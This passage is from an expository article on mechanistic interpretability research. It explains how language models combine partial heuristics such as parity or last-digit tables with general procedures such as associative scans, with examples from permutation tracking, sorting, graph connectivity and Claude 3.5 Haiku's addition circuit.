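# Language models that combine partial heuristics with general algorithms

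## What it means for a model to mix a heuristic with an algorithm

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes down the procedure that the weights carry out, so researchers who want to know it have to analyze the trained model's internals. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

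On some tasks, a language model combines a simple rule that rules out many possible answers with a more general computation that picks among the rest. Similarly, a person multiplying 37 by 43 can see at once that the product ends in 1, which eliminates nine in ten numbers, but they still have to do the multiplication to find the answer. Researchers have documented this combination in models that track shuffled objects, add numbers or compare sentences. Most of those models date from 2019 to 2024 and many are tiny by present standards, so the findings describe them and not the strongest systems of 2026.

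### Algorithm or memorisation

Researchers first asked whether a model that correctly completes "226 − 68 =" carries out a subtraction procedure that would work for any pair of numbers or recalls an answer memorised from its training text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) took up this question in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and concluded that the four pretrained models they studied use a mechanism "somewhere in the middle": a large collection of memorised rules, each covering some pattern of inputs.

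The choice between a stored table and a general procedure is a natural starting point, because a table is useless for sums missing from it, while a procedure handles new sums as well as old ones. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, still uses this framing. It describes training as a passage from a memorising circuit to a generalising one (a circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task), and it contrasts genuine reasoning with shortcuts.

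A model can use more than one mechanism to produce an answer. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow a set of objects through a long series of shuffles. Some of the models first computed whether the shuffles amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, then found the rest of the answer by a general method. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal to solve the problem that way. Memorisation cannot explain the results, because the models were right on sequences they had never seen, and the training set held only 900,000 sequences of 100 shuffles, out of more than 10⁷⁷ possible ones even with just three objects. But the procedure is not one that a textbook would give either, so it would be wrong to classify these models as either memorising answers or running a standard algorithm.

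### How a transformer computes an answer

These models are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or numbers from a fixed vocabulary. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes the vectors through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

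*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a description of this stack that much later work relies on. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless some component cancels it. Because contributions add, several unrelated rules can each push towards an answer without any part of the model coordinating them.

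Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. A layer usually has several heads working independently. In "226 − 68 =", heads carry information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer. MLP neurons work on one position at a time. A neuron responds to some pattern in the vector there, such as both numbers being odd, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response.

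After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Llama 3 8B, one of the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the model produces the answer 158 in one step.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it answers. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) works out one such limit exactly, for the task of telling which pairs of points in a network are connected by a path. In the simplified transformer the paper analyses, each layer can multiply together three copies of its current table of connections, which triples the length of path it can trace. Two layers can therefore trace paths of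 up to nine links, and L layers can trace up to 3^L. The paper also proves that if the weights contain no negative values, the model will give a wrong answer for some network with points 3^L + 1 links apart. For a transformer, then, a general algorithm has to mean a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of the task within the limits of the model's size.

### Instruments for looking inside

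A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations, the internal values the model computes while processing an input. Li and colleagues used probes to find the layer at which the odd-or-even property becomes readable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that the model may not use it.

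Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular activation to produce its output. The experimenter runs the model on one input, replaces the activation with its value from a different input, and checks whether the output changes. For example, Nikankin and colleagues could run the model on "226 − 68 =", replace one component's activation with its value from "21 + 17 =", and measure how far the probabilities shifted from 158 towards 38.

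Ablation removes a component of a model, or replaces its output with zero or an average, to see what the model loses. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers and then deleted the second attention layer from each. All the models had sorted perfectly before the deletion, and some still did afterward. The accuracy of the others fell to about zero, so models with identical scores had been sorting in different ways.

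The logit lens applies the model's final readout to a middle layer, as if the computation had stopped there. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced it and found that GPT-2's predictions often pass from nonsense through shallow guesses to better ones. For example, after "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", the final prediction was a comma, and the correct word was "billion". The lens shows only part of what the activations contain, and on some models it shows little. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on the passage tested.

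### Narrowing and completing

A heuristic is a rule that takes little computation but determines only part of the answer, or gives the right answer only on some inputs. A mixed mechanism is a computation inside one model in which heuristics and a more general procedure both contribute to the answer. The simplest form has two steps. Let x be the input and Y the set of all possible answers. The narrowing step maps x to a candidate set S(x), the members of Y that the heuristic does not rule out. The completing step picks the answer from S(x).

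The size of the narrowing, in bits, is

log₂|Y| − log₂|S(x)|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of answers in a set. One bit is a halving. Take three objects that someone has shuffled. They can end up in six orders, so log₂|Y| is about 2.58. Three of those orders take an even number of two-object swaps to reach and three take an odd number, a property that mathematicians call parity. Knowing the parity leaves three candidates, or 1.58 bits, and the narrowing is exactly one bit. With five objects there are 120 orders and parity leaves 60, which is again one bit, but now out of 6.9. The same heuristic supplies 39% of the information needed in the small problem and 14% in the larger one, and the completing step has to find the rest.

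This measure treats all answers as equally likely and counts information regardless of the computation needed to get it. The bit that parity supplies may take far less computation than any of the others. A rule can also supply many bits and still discard the right answer along with the wrong ones.

Real models also seldom have sharply defined candidate sets. In the sorting models that still worked without their second attention layer, the first layer spreads its attention over several numbers that might come next. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesise that these numbers form a candidate set, from which the MLP layers and the final readout then select. The size of this set depends on the attention threshold used to count its members. With a minimum attention weight of 0.04, the set held about 3.6 of the 16 numbers in the list on average, which narrows the choice by roughly two bits.

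### Two senses of "heuristic"

The definition of a heuristic has an "or" in it because the literature uses the word for two different things. Parity is a rule that is incomplete but always right. It never excludes the true order of the objects, but it doesn't identify that order either, unless there are only two objects. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) instead uses the word for solutions that score well on data like the training data but generalise poorly. Its example is the rule that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. This rule is complete, because it gives an answer for every pair of sentences, but some of its answers are wrong.

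Ye and colleagues give a clear example of a heuristic that is complete but fallible. In a random network, two points that both have many links are probably connected, so a model can guess whether they are connected from link counts alone, without tracing a path. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on random networks of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new networks of the same sort, but their accuracy dropped to nearly zero on networks made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate clusters of ten in which every point links to every other. Counting links fails on the clusters because all 20 points have nine links, whichever cluster they are in. In theory, the models had enough layers to do better, because the longest path in a ten-point chain is nine links, which is just within the reach of two layers.

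A partial rule and a complete but fallible rule fail in different ways, and only the second can be mistaken for a full solution. A model that had learned only parity would have to guess among the three orders of three objects that have the right parity. It would be right a third of the time, which any test would reveal. If parity works but the step that completes the answer fails, the errors are identifiable because the wrong answers still have the right parity. A complete but fallible rule can score close to 100% as long as the test inputs resemble the training inputs. It fails only on inputs that break the correlation it depends on, and a test set drawn from the same source as the training data may contain hardly any.

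The parity rule is always mathematically correct, but a trained model learns only an approximation of it, and Li and colleagues found that this approximation also breaks down on long enough sequences. It takes experiments to establish whether a given model computes the rule correctly.

Some writers use "heuristic" even more loosely. The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* counts any local, interpretable and simple function that a network learns from data, down to single Boolean operations. The post concedes that it has no settled definition, and that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if enough of them are allowed. Under such a broad usage, a general algorithm is itself made of heuristics, so it is meaningless to ask whether a model mixes the two. The question becomes meaningful again if we judge each part by what it achieves alone, meaning whether it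 determines the answer and on which inputs it is right, however simple its inner workings.

### Four arrangements

The definition directly describes a model that first narrows the possible answers and then finds the right one. The shuffled-object models, with their parity step, are the clearest example. The sorting models that need both attention layers seem to work similarly. To produce the next number in order, such a model has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. The first layer's attention lands on the right number about 86% of the time, and the second layer's does so about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer also gives the second an upper bound, so that the second need only search between the current number and that bound.

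Gatmiry and colleagues tested the idea by forcing the first layer's attention onto numbers they chose as bounds while the current number was 250. The second layer's preferred number usually fell between 250 and the chosen bound, and rose as the bound rose until it levelled off at around 300. This is strong evidence that the second layer uses the hint, but weaker evidence that the hint explains the gain in accuracy, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis.

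A model can also compute two partial answers in parallel and intersect them. Neither comes first, so it is arbitrary which one we call the narrowing step. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 0 to 99. If one pathway narrows it to ten consecutive numbers, that removes 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and if another fixes its last digit, that removes 3.3 more. Together they remove all 6.6, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one with a given last digit. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers in roughly this way. The bits add up like this only when the constraints are independent. If two rules both test whether a number is even, the second removes nothing more.

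The arithmetic models that Nikankin and colleagues studied have far more rules, and each is weaker. Each rule adds a little to the logits of the answers that fit some pattern, and the answer with the highest total wins. The model outputs the y that maximises Σᵢ aᵢ(x)·vᵢ(y), where aᵢ(x) is how strongly rule i responds to the input and vᵢ(y) is how much it favours the answer y. No rule removes anything from Y, so strictly the rules produce a ranking, not a candidate set. The difference between voting and intersecting is one of degree, though. If two rules each strongly favour their own set of answers, whatever lies in both sets will get the highest total, which is effectively an intersection. A single mistaken rule does more damage in an intersection, where it excludes the right answer, than in a vote, where the other rules can make up for it.

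In the remaining arrangement, early components compute a shallow feature, such as which words two sentences share, and later components use it to compute something more general, without any narrowing of answers. Bhaskar and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, where attention heads that match repeated words also support the model's more general behaviour. They had set out to test a different account, in which a heuristic and a better solution occupy separate parts of the network and compete. Ye and colleagues describe something closer to that competition. Under certain symmetry assumptions, the weights of their simplified transformer split into one channel that traces paths and another that counts links, and training strengthens one at the expense of the other. If a heuristic and an algorithm compete in this way, removing the heuristic should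 leave the algorithm intact. In BERT, however, removing the word-matching heads sharply reduced accuracy on the sentence pairs that word matching gets wrong.

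## Tracking shuffled objects: an odd-or-even check, then a general method

The shuffling task is mathematically exact, so Li and colleagues could work out what several procedures would look like inside a model, then compare trained models with those predictions.

### The task

The model reads a list of actions, one token each. An action rearranges a row of objects by position, for example by swapping whichever two objects stand first. After every action the model has to output the order in which the objects now stand, which Li and colleagues call the state. If the actions are a(0), a(1) and so on, the state after action t is their product, read from left to right:

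s(t) = a(0) · a(1) · … · a(t)

Sₙ is the set of all rearrangements of n objects, and mathematicians call this exercise the word problem on Sₙ. S₃ has six members and S₅ has 120. The example below uses S₃ and starts from ABC. Rotating left moves the first object to the end.

| Action | Order afterwards | Parity of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the first two | BAC | odd |
| Rotate left | ACB | even |
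| Swap the last two | ABC | odd |
| Swap the outer two | CBA | odd |

A model cannot get this answer just by counting how often each action occurs, because the order of the actions matters. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then rotating left gives ACB, while rotating left first and then swapping gives CBA.

To find the parity, however, a model only has to count the odd actions. A swap is odd, and a rotation of three objects is even because it takes two swaps. The final state is odd if the number of odd actions is odd, and even otherwise. Three of the four actions here are odd, so the final state is odd, which leaves BAC, ACB and CBA. Parity gives only one bit on either task, so a model that found it on S₅ and guessed the rest would be right one time in 60 instead of one in 120.

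### Why five objects are harder than three

Li and colleagues chose S₅ because many other tasks reduce to it. David Barrington proved in 1986 that its word problem is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that one can translate any problem in the class into a sequence of shuffles of five objects. The class includes evaluating logical formulas and simulating any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time.

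*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) relates these levels of difficulty to programming. Programs that copy or exchange the values of variables are at the hardest level, along with S₅. Programs that only update a variable from its own value, as in x = x + 5, are one level down, along with S₃.

S₃ belongs to an easier class, TC⁰, whose circuits have gates that can count and a depth that doesn't grow with the input. The example shows why. Any rearrangement of three objects is a left rotation by zero, one or two places, followed in half of the cases by a swap of the first two. The four actions in the table rotate left by 0, 1, 2 and 1 places, and all except the plain rotation also include the swap. Each swap reverses the direction of every later rotation, so the total rotation is 0 − 1 − 2 + 1 = −2 places. This is the same as one place to the left,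 since rotating three places changes nothing. The number of swaps, three, is odd, so one swap remains. Rotating ABC left by one place gives BCA, and swapping the first two gives CBA.

This method needs only the number of swaps and the signed sum of the rotations. Both are sums over the whole list, so a transformer can in principle compute them in a fixed number of layers.

No such method is known for S₅. Parity can be separated out in the same way, but the 60 even rearrangements that remain, called A₅, do not break down into counters. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width cannot track S₅ at every length unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Complexity theorists believe they differ, but papers from autumn 2026 still assume this without proof. The result applies to sequences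 of unbounded length, so it does not rule out a 12-layer model handling 100 actions.

### Four procedures a transformer could use

The most obvious procedure is sequential, with each layer applying one more action to the state that the layer below computed, as a person would when working down the table. A sequence of 100 actions would then need about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M, the model that Li and colleagues used most, has 12.

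At the other extreme, the parallel procedure computes the whole answer in a fixed number of layers. The two counts described above would do this for S₃.

The associative algorithm (AA) lies between these two. It relies on the fact that one can group the actions in a product in any way without changing the result, as long as they stay in sequence. Let h(t, l) be what the model stores at position t after layer l. The rule is

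h(t, 0) = a(t)

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

where anything before the start of the list counts as no change. After l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the most recent 2^l actions. Seven layers cover 128 actions, which is more than enough for a list of 100.

In the example, the first layer merges the actions in pairs. Swapping the first two objects and then rotating left has the same effect as swapping the last two. Swapping the last two and then the outer two has the same effect as rotating left. The second layer merges these two results. Swapping the last two turns ABC into ACB, and rotating left then gives CBA. The model computes the states at all positions in parallel, so it doesn't use the state after three actions to compute the state after four.

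This kind of merging is called an associative scan. Liu and colleagues drew on older work on circuits to show how to build it into a transformer. They proved that the transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input length and a width that does not depend on the length. It does this by storing the combined effect of a stretch of actions, which can be computed without knowing the state in which the stretch begins. Liu and colleagues call any solution with far fewer layers than steps a "shortcut", so the term includes procedures that are right on every input.

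In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) show that the two-layer networks they analyse, which have to combine all k actions at once, need a width that grows roughly as 2^k. A deeper network that merges neighbouring pairs needs only about log₂ k layers, and the width required for each merge stays constant.

These proofs construct solutions but do not establish that training will find them. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, including S₅, with sequences of 100 steps. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on each automaton. But the researchers made only a preliminary attempt to find out how the models did it, and did not claim that the models implement the constructed solutions.

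The fourth procedure is the parity-associative algorithm (PAA), and it is the mixed mechanism. Each position now stores two quantities, the parity ε and the rest of the information about the state, κ, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement:

ε(t, 0) = parity of s(t), and ε(t, l) = ε(t, l − 1)

κ(t, 0) = a(t), and κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1), κ(t, l − 1))

The model computes ε in a few early layers, and later layers pass it along unchanged. It builds up κ with a scan that uses an operation called comp instead of ordinary multiplication.

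Suppose the complement in this example is the identity of the last object. The three odd orders end in different letters, as do the three even ones, so parity and the last object together determine the order. The parity step leaves BAC, ACB and CBA. The first pair of actions turns ABC into ACB, which is odd and ends in B. The second pair amounts to a rotation that moves the first object, A, to last place. The final order is therefore CBA, the only odd order ending in A.

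That merge needs the parity of the first pair as well as the last object after it. For example, ACB and CAB both end in B, but rotating them left gives CBA and ABC, which end in A and C. No other choice of complement avoids this problem, on S₃ or on S₅. Li and colleagues deliberately leave comp unspecified, and their sketch gives it only the two complements. A working version would also have to read the parities, or keep extra information in κ.

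### The patching evidence

Li and colleagues used 900,000 sequences per task for training and kept another 100,000 for analysis. In most experiments, they started with a Pythia-160M already pretrained on general text and trained it for 20 passes over the training sequences to predict the state after every action. The input contains only the actions, never the earlier states, so the model cannot build on its previous outputs and has to compute each state in a single pass through its layers.

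To tell the procedures apart, they took a clean sequence and a corrupted copy with a different first action, so that the two ended in different states. They ran the model on the corrupted copy, but at one chosen layer they replaced the activations at the first few positions with those from the clean run. They call this prefix patching. They measured the effect as

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

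where D is the log-probability of the clean final state minus that of the corrupted one. The value is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

The algorithms differ in how long the patched prefix has to be. In the four-action example under AA, information about the first action sits only at the first position before any merging, so patching that position is enough. After one layer, the final position still needs the merged pair stored at the second position, so the patch has to extend to the second position. After two layers, the answer is at the fourth position, so the patch has to include that position. For longer lists, the required prefix keeps doubling from layer to layer. A sequential procedure would lengthen it by one position per layer, and a parallel one would have moved everything to the final position after a fixed number of layers.

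Some trained models showed the doubling pattern of AA. Others showed a pattern with an extra region in the middle layers, where a partial prefix restored only about half of the effect. Both patterns appeared on S₃ and S₅, even among runs that differed only in the order of the training data. Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential procedure or the fully parallel one, although a parallel solution exists for S₃. On S₃, the PAA models compute one of the two counts that the parallel solution needs and get the rest by a scan.

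To explain the middle region, Li and colleagues separated the pairs of sequences by parity. When the clean and corrupted sequences ended in states of the same parity, so that only the complement differed, PAA models showed the same doubling pattern as AA models. When the final states had opposite parity, AA models still showed the doubling pattern, but the results for PAA models changed abruptly at around layers 3 to 5. Restoring a partial prefix before those layers gave predictions with the clean parity, and restoring it after them gave predictions with the wrong parity. By then the parity had already reached the final position, where the patch could not change it, but the complement had not yet arrived.

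The patch changes the complement but not the parity, which is the best evidence that the models have two parts. We wouldn't expect a model that computed the whole state in one piece to produce answers that are wrong specifically in their parity.

Deleting activations gave results compatible with the scan. When Li and colleagues set the activations at a single position to zero, the damage was severe at any position in the early layers. In later layers only a few widely spaced positions still mattered, and in the last layers no single earlier position did. Both types of model showed this pattern, as expected if both merge stretches of increasing length.

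### Probes, attention heads and geometry

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of activations. The probes could read the parity of the state from early intermediate layers in PAA models, but only from the final layer in some AA models and from no layer in others. In both types, the accuracy of probes for the full state rose roughly exponentially with depth, because each additional layer made the state readable for much longer sequences.

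On S₃, from about the second layer of a PAA model, the state probe assigned a probability of about 1/3 to the correct state, as expected if the model had so far established only the parity. According to the probes, then, the model computes parity slightly earlier than the patching experiment indicates.

The attention heads suggest how the models find the parity. Liu and colleagues had shown that one transformer layer is enough in principle, because an attention head can count the odd actions by averaging over all earlier positions, and the MLP can convert this count to odd or even. Li and colleagues found heads in PAA models that attend almost exclusively to odd actions. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it gave significantly more attention to odd actions than to even ones.

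| Model | Highest parity-head score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|
| PAA on S₃ | 90.1% | 86.4% |
| AA on S₃ | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| PAA on S₅ | 83.6% | 80.6% |
| AA on S₅ | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The high-scoring heads are all in the first four layers, where a model would need them. Some cover only part of the list. One responds to odd actions near the middle and another to odd actions near the end, so the model probably combines several heads to get the count. The patching results make it likely that the model uses the information these heads collect, which attention alone would not prove.

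In AA models, the strongest attention links form a tree in which later layers connect positions that are further apart. The tree has redundant and crossing branches. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap because the model has to produce an answer at every position, not just the last.

Li and colleagues projected the vectors for the six states in the last layers of PAA models on S₃ into three dimensions and got a triangular prism. One axis separates even states from odd ones. In the plane at right angles to it, the states form three clusters at the corners of a triangle, each containing one even state and one odd state. The corner encodes the complement, which is the information needed besides parity to identify the state. All the PAA models they examined on S₃ had this shape, but they encoded the complement differently, with different pairs of states sharing a corner.

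The mathematics of S₃ may explain the prism shape. Marchetti and colleagues describe how to break a set of transformations such as S₃ into its simplest independent components, which here are a constant, a one-dimensional parity component, and a two-dimensional component. A prism with one axis for parity and a plane for the rest fits that breakdown, although Li and colleagues do not make this connection.

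The evidence for S₅ is less complete. In one PAA model, the states again mirrored each other across a parity axis and formed four clusters based on the position of the first object, with positions four and five sharing a cluster. But each cluster contains many states, and three dimensions were not enough to separate them, so it remains largely unclear how the model distinguishes the 60 candidates left after parity is known.

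### How far the identification goes

Li and colleagues note that a model that runs AA or PAA must show the corresponding signatures, but a model could also show them while doing something more complicated. The tests are therefore better at ruling procedures out than at confirming that a rule like the one for κ describes what the layers compute.

The heuristic is the better understood part of PAA. Parity has an explicit formula and a known way to be computed in one layer, and a set of heads attends to the right tokens. For the completing step, called comp, we have only a doubling pattern. Li and colleagues report that different runs seem to learn different versions of comp, and they describe the mechanism as brittle and perhaps based on heuristics or memorisation. PAA models also tend to get the parity right on longer sequences than the full state. Part of the difficulty may be that the merge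 depends on parity, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

If comp does turn out to rely on memorised cases, the usual description of PAA as a heuristic followed by an algorithm will need qualifying. The scan would still have a general structure, since it merges neighbouring stretches in the right order, but the merge would be reliable only for some pairs of inputs.

### Later work on the same kind of task

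*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) independently supports the narrowing step. In it, He, Fan and colleagues prove that if a fixed-depth circuit can compute a feature of the answer that leaves at most m candidates, then such a circuit can guess among them and be right at least 1/m of the time. On S₅, parity leaves 60 candidates, so this accuracy is 1/60. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth circuit can do noticeably better on long enough sequences.

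They also trained small transformers on S₅, supplying the correct state at every position as the target. Of 30 runs with four-layer models, 21 learned the parity. Those 21 identified the exact state 1.5% to 2% of the time, close to the 1/60 expected from guessing among states of the right parity. Nearly all the others scored around 1/120, the rate expected from guessing among all states. The 21 models had learned the parity heuristic but no method for narrowing the answer to a single state. The PAA hypothesis implies that such a partial mechanism should be possible, and here a different group found it in models trained from scratch.

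Li and colleagues' models went further, perhaps because they had more layers and more training examples. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and was trained on 18 million examples (20 passes over 900,000 sequences), while He and colleagues' models had four layers and were trained on about 1.5 million examples at the shorter lengths. Depth is probably not the whole explanation, because some of the S₅ runs failed on sequences of only 16 actions, which four rounds of pairwise merging would cover.

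He and colleagues found the same behaviour with a feature other than parity. One of their tasks uses 60 transformations that combine the even rearrangements of four objects with a counter that has five settings. Counting narrows the answer to one of 15 groups, each containing four possible answers. On long sequences, the models picked the right group at least 99.9% of the time and the right answer 25% of the time. Counting supplied 3.9 of the 5.9 bits needed to identify the answer, and the models guessed the rest. A fixed-depth solution for the whole task exists, as it does for S₃, but the models did not learn it.

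A₅ is a useful control because all of its rearrangements are even, so parity gives no information. On A₅, models with two layers could track about 8 actions, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Doubling the depth therefore roughly quadrupled the number of actions a model could track. A sequential procedure would only double that number, whereas an ideal scan that merges two stretches of the sequence per layer would square it. The longest sequences in this comparison had 128 actions, which may have limited the eight-layer figure. These results fit some form of merging better than step-by-step tracking, but they do not match an ideal scan.

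Other results suggest that transformers do not learn the task easily. In the 2026 benchmark paper *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, transformers trained directly on tasks at the level of S₅ failed even on sequences like those in their training data. Liu and colleagues did succeed on S₅, but they reported the best of 20 runs and described the training as highly unstable. The analyses of AA and PAA therefore describe successful runs and do not show that a transformer trained on this task will usually learn either algorithm.

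### From shuffles to ordinary text

Li and colleagues studied small, specially trained models and leave open whether models use these mechanisms beyond the permutation task, particularly on situations described in natural language. The hierarchy paper tested leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models without further training. Their accuracy on tasks at the levels of S₃ and S₅ fell sharply as sequences grew, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. The paper measured only whether answers were correct, so its results do not show which mechanism fails.

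He and colleagues tested the openly available Qwen3 models on A₅, described in words as an object going through a series of rotations. When the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, could write out its reasoning, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When the researchers replaced the written reasoning with filler, no model was right more than 3% of the time. They also tried a simpler task that requires only parity, tracking a coin that someone turns over or leaves alone. Without their written reasoning, the models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. At least in this format, the models could not compute parity in a single pass.

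Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give a reason to doubt that a scan would help much in a long conversation. They count Li and colleagues' result among the clever solutions that models of limited depth find for sequences of a particular length. A state that a model computes in a deep layer at one word is not available to the shallower layers at later words, so the model cannot easily build on it. The permutation task does not test for this limitation because the model only has to report each state, whereas understanding a story also requires using the current state to interpret the next sentence.

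The most direct challenge comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* by Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They gave pretrained models short texts about seven boxes, in which someone puts objects in, takes them out or moves them, and then asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe for every object's location was right less than 30% of the time for the objects mentioned, against about 12% for guessing. A probe for the contents of the box asked about was right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model therefore did not maintain a record of all the boxes as it read.

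CodeLlama-13B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B gathered the relevant mentions in parallel at the last word of the question, rather than working through the changes layer by layer. If they had worked layer by layer, the earlier contents of the box should have been readable in earlier layers than the final contents, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence in either model. For removals, the models relied on a fragile rule that lowers the removed object's score for every box, not just the one it came from. This rule led to errors that the researchers predicted and then confirmed.

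Tang and colleagues contrast this with the layered merging in Li and colleagues' models. They suspect the wording of the task explains the difference. Their texts name each object whenever it moves, so a model can often find the answer by looking up names. An instruction such as "swap the first two" doesn't name the objects, so a model has to work out the earlier moves to know which ones were swapped. A version of the box task that refers to objects only by position would test this explanation.

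## Adding two numbers: rough size combined with exact last digit

Several language models add two numbers by computing two partial answers in parallel and combining them. One is the rough size of the sum, and the other is its exact last digit. The shuffling models also combine partial answers, but they compute parity first, and the later merging depends on it.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-documented case is a single sum, 36 + 59, in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model gets to 95 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

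A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, built from up to 30 million "features". Only a few hundred features are active on any one token, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. An attribution graph shows how these features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The method reuses the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graph shows what information reaches a position but not why the attention heads moved it there.

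To find out what the features in the addition graph respond to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature for sums of a certain size shows up as a diagonal band, and one for numbers with certain last digits as a lattice of points.

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, written _6 + _9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates another for "the sum ends in 5". A second path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of intermediate precision. The paths combine near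 the end of the network, and together they favour 95. The graph never shows the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, although Claude describes that method when asked.

The table entries are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. A single feature that detected every pair of digits that makes 5, directly from the digits themselves, would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for those pairs are made up of the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if both correct pairs pass the threshold, at least one of the wrong pairs must pass it too. The model therefore needs an intermediate step in which features respond to more specific combinations, such as _6 + _9. Later features then collect the combinations that give the same result.

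### Why two incomplete answers are enough

Suppose, for illustration, that "near 92" allows any number from 88 to 96. Only one of those nine numbers, 95, ends in 5. A range this narrow never contains two numbers with the same last digit, but it can miss the right answer. The range from 86 to 94 contains no number ending in 5, and the range from 80 to 88 contains only 85, which is wrong.

The model's features do not have sharp edges like this, and a slightly more realistic picture is that the model picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its estimate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the answer will be right if the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85, so the model would answer 95. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, and the model would be wrong by ten.

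This combination also makes carrying unnecessary. In written addition, 6 + 9 = 15 puts a 5 in the ones column and carries a 1 into the tens. The last-digit path drops that 1. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8, so the answer has to be 85 without the carry or 95 with it, and a rough estimate of the size is enough to decide between them.

### Disrupting one path at a time

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to the negative of its normal value and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer.

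Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including the "near 92" feature. Suppressing the size features of the two numbers did the reverse. This is good evidence that neither path depends on the other.

The specific wrong answers are harder to explain. The model confidently answered 98 when "ends in 6" was suppressed. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

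The researchers also suppressed the _6 + _9 feature alone, which spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. So the model still had a rough estimate of the sum, and on this prompt the estimate was precise enough for a last digit to single out one answer.

To look beyond this one sum, Ameisen and colleagues examined the connection weights between all the features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums. They again found that features for single numbers feed table entries, which feed features for properties of the sum. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers. The published examples are still a favourable selection, since Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

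### The same table entry in a journal citation

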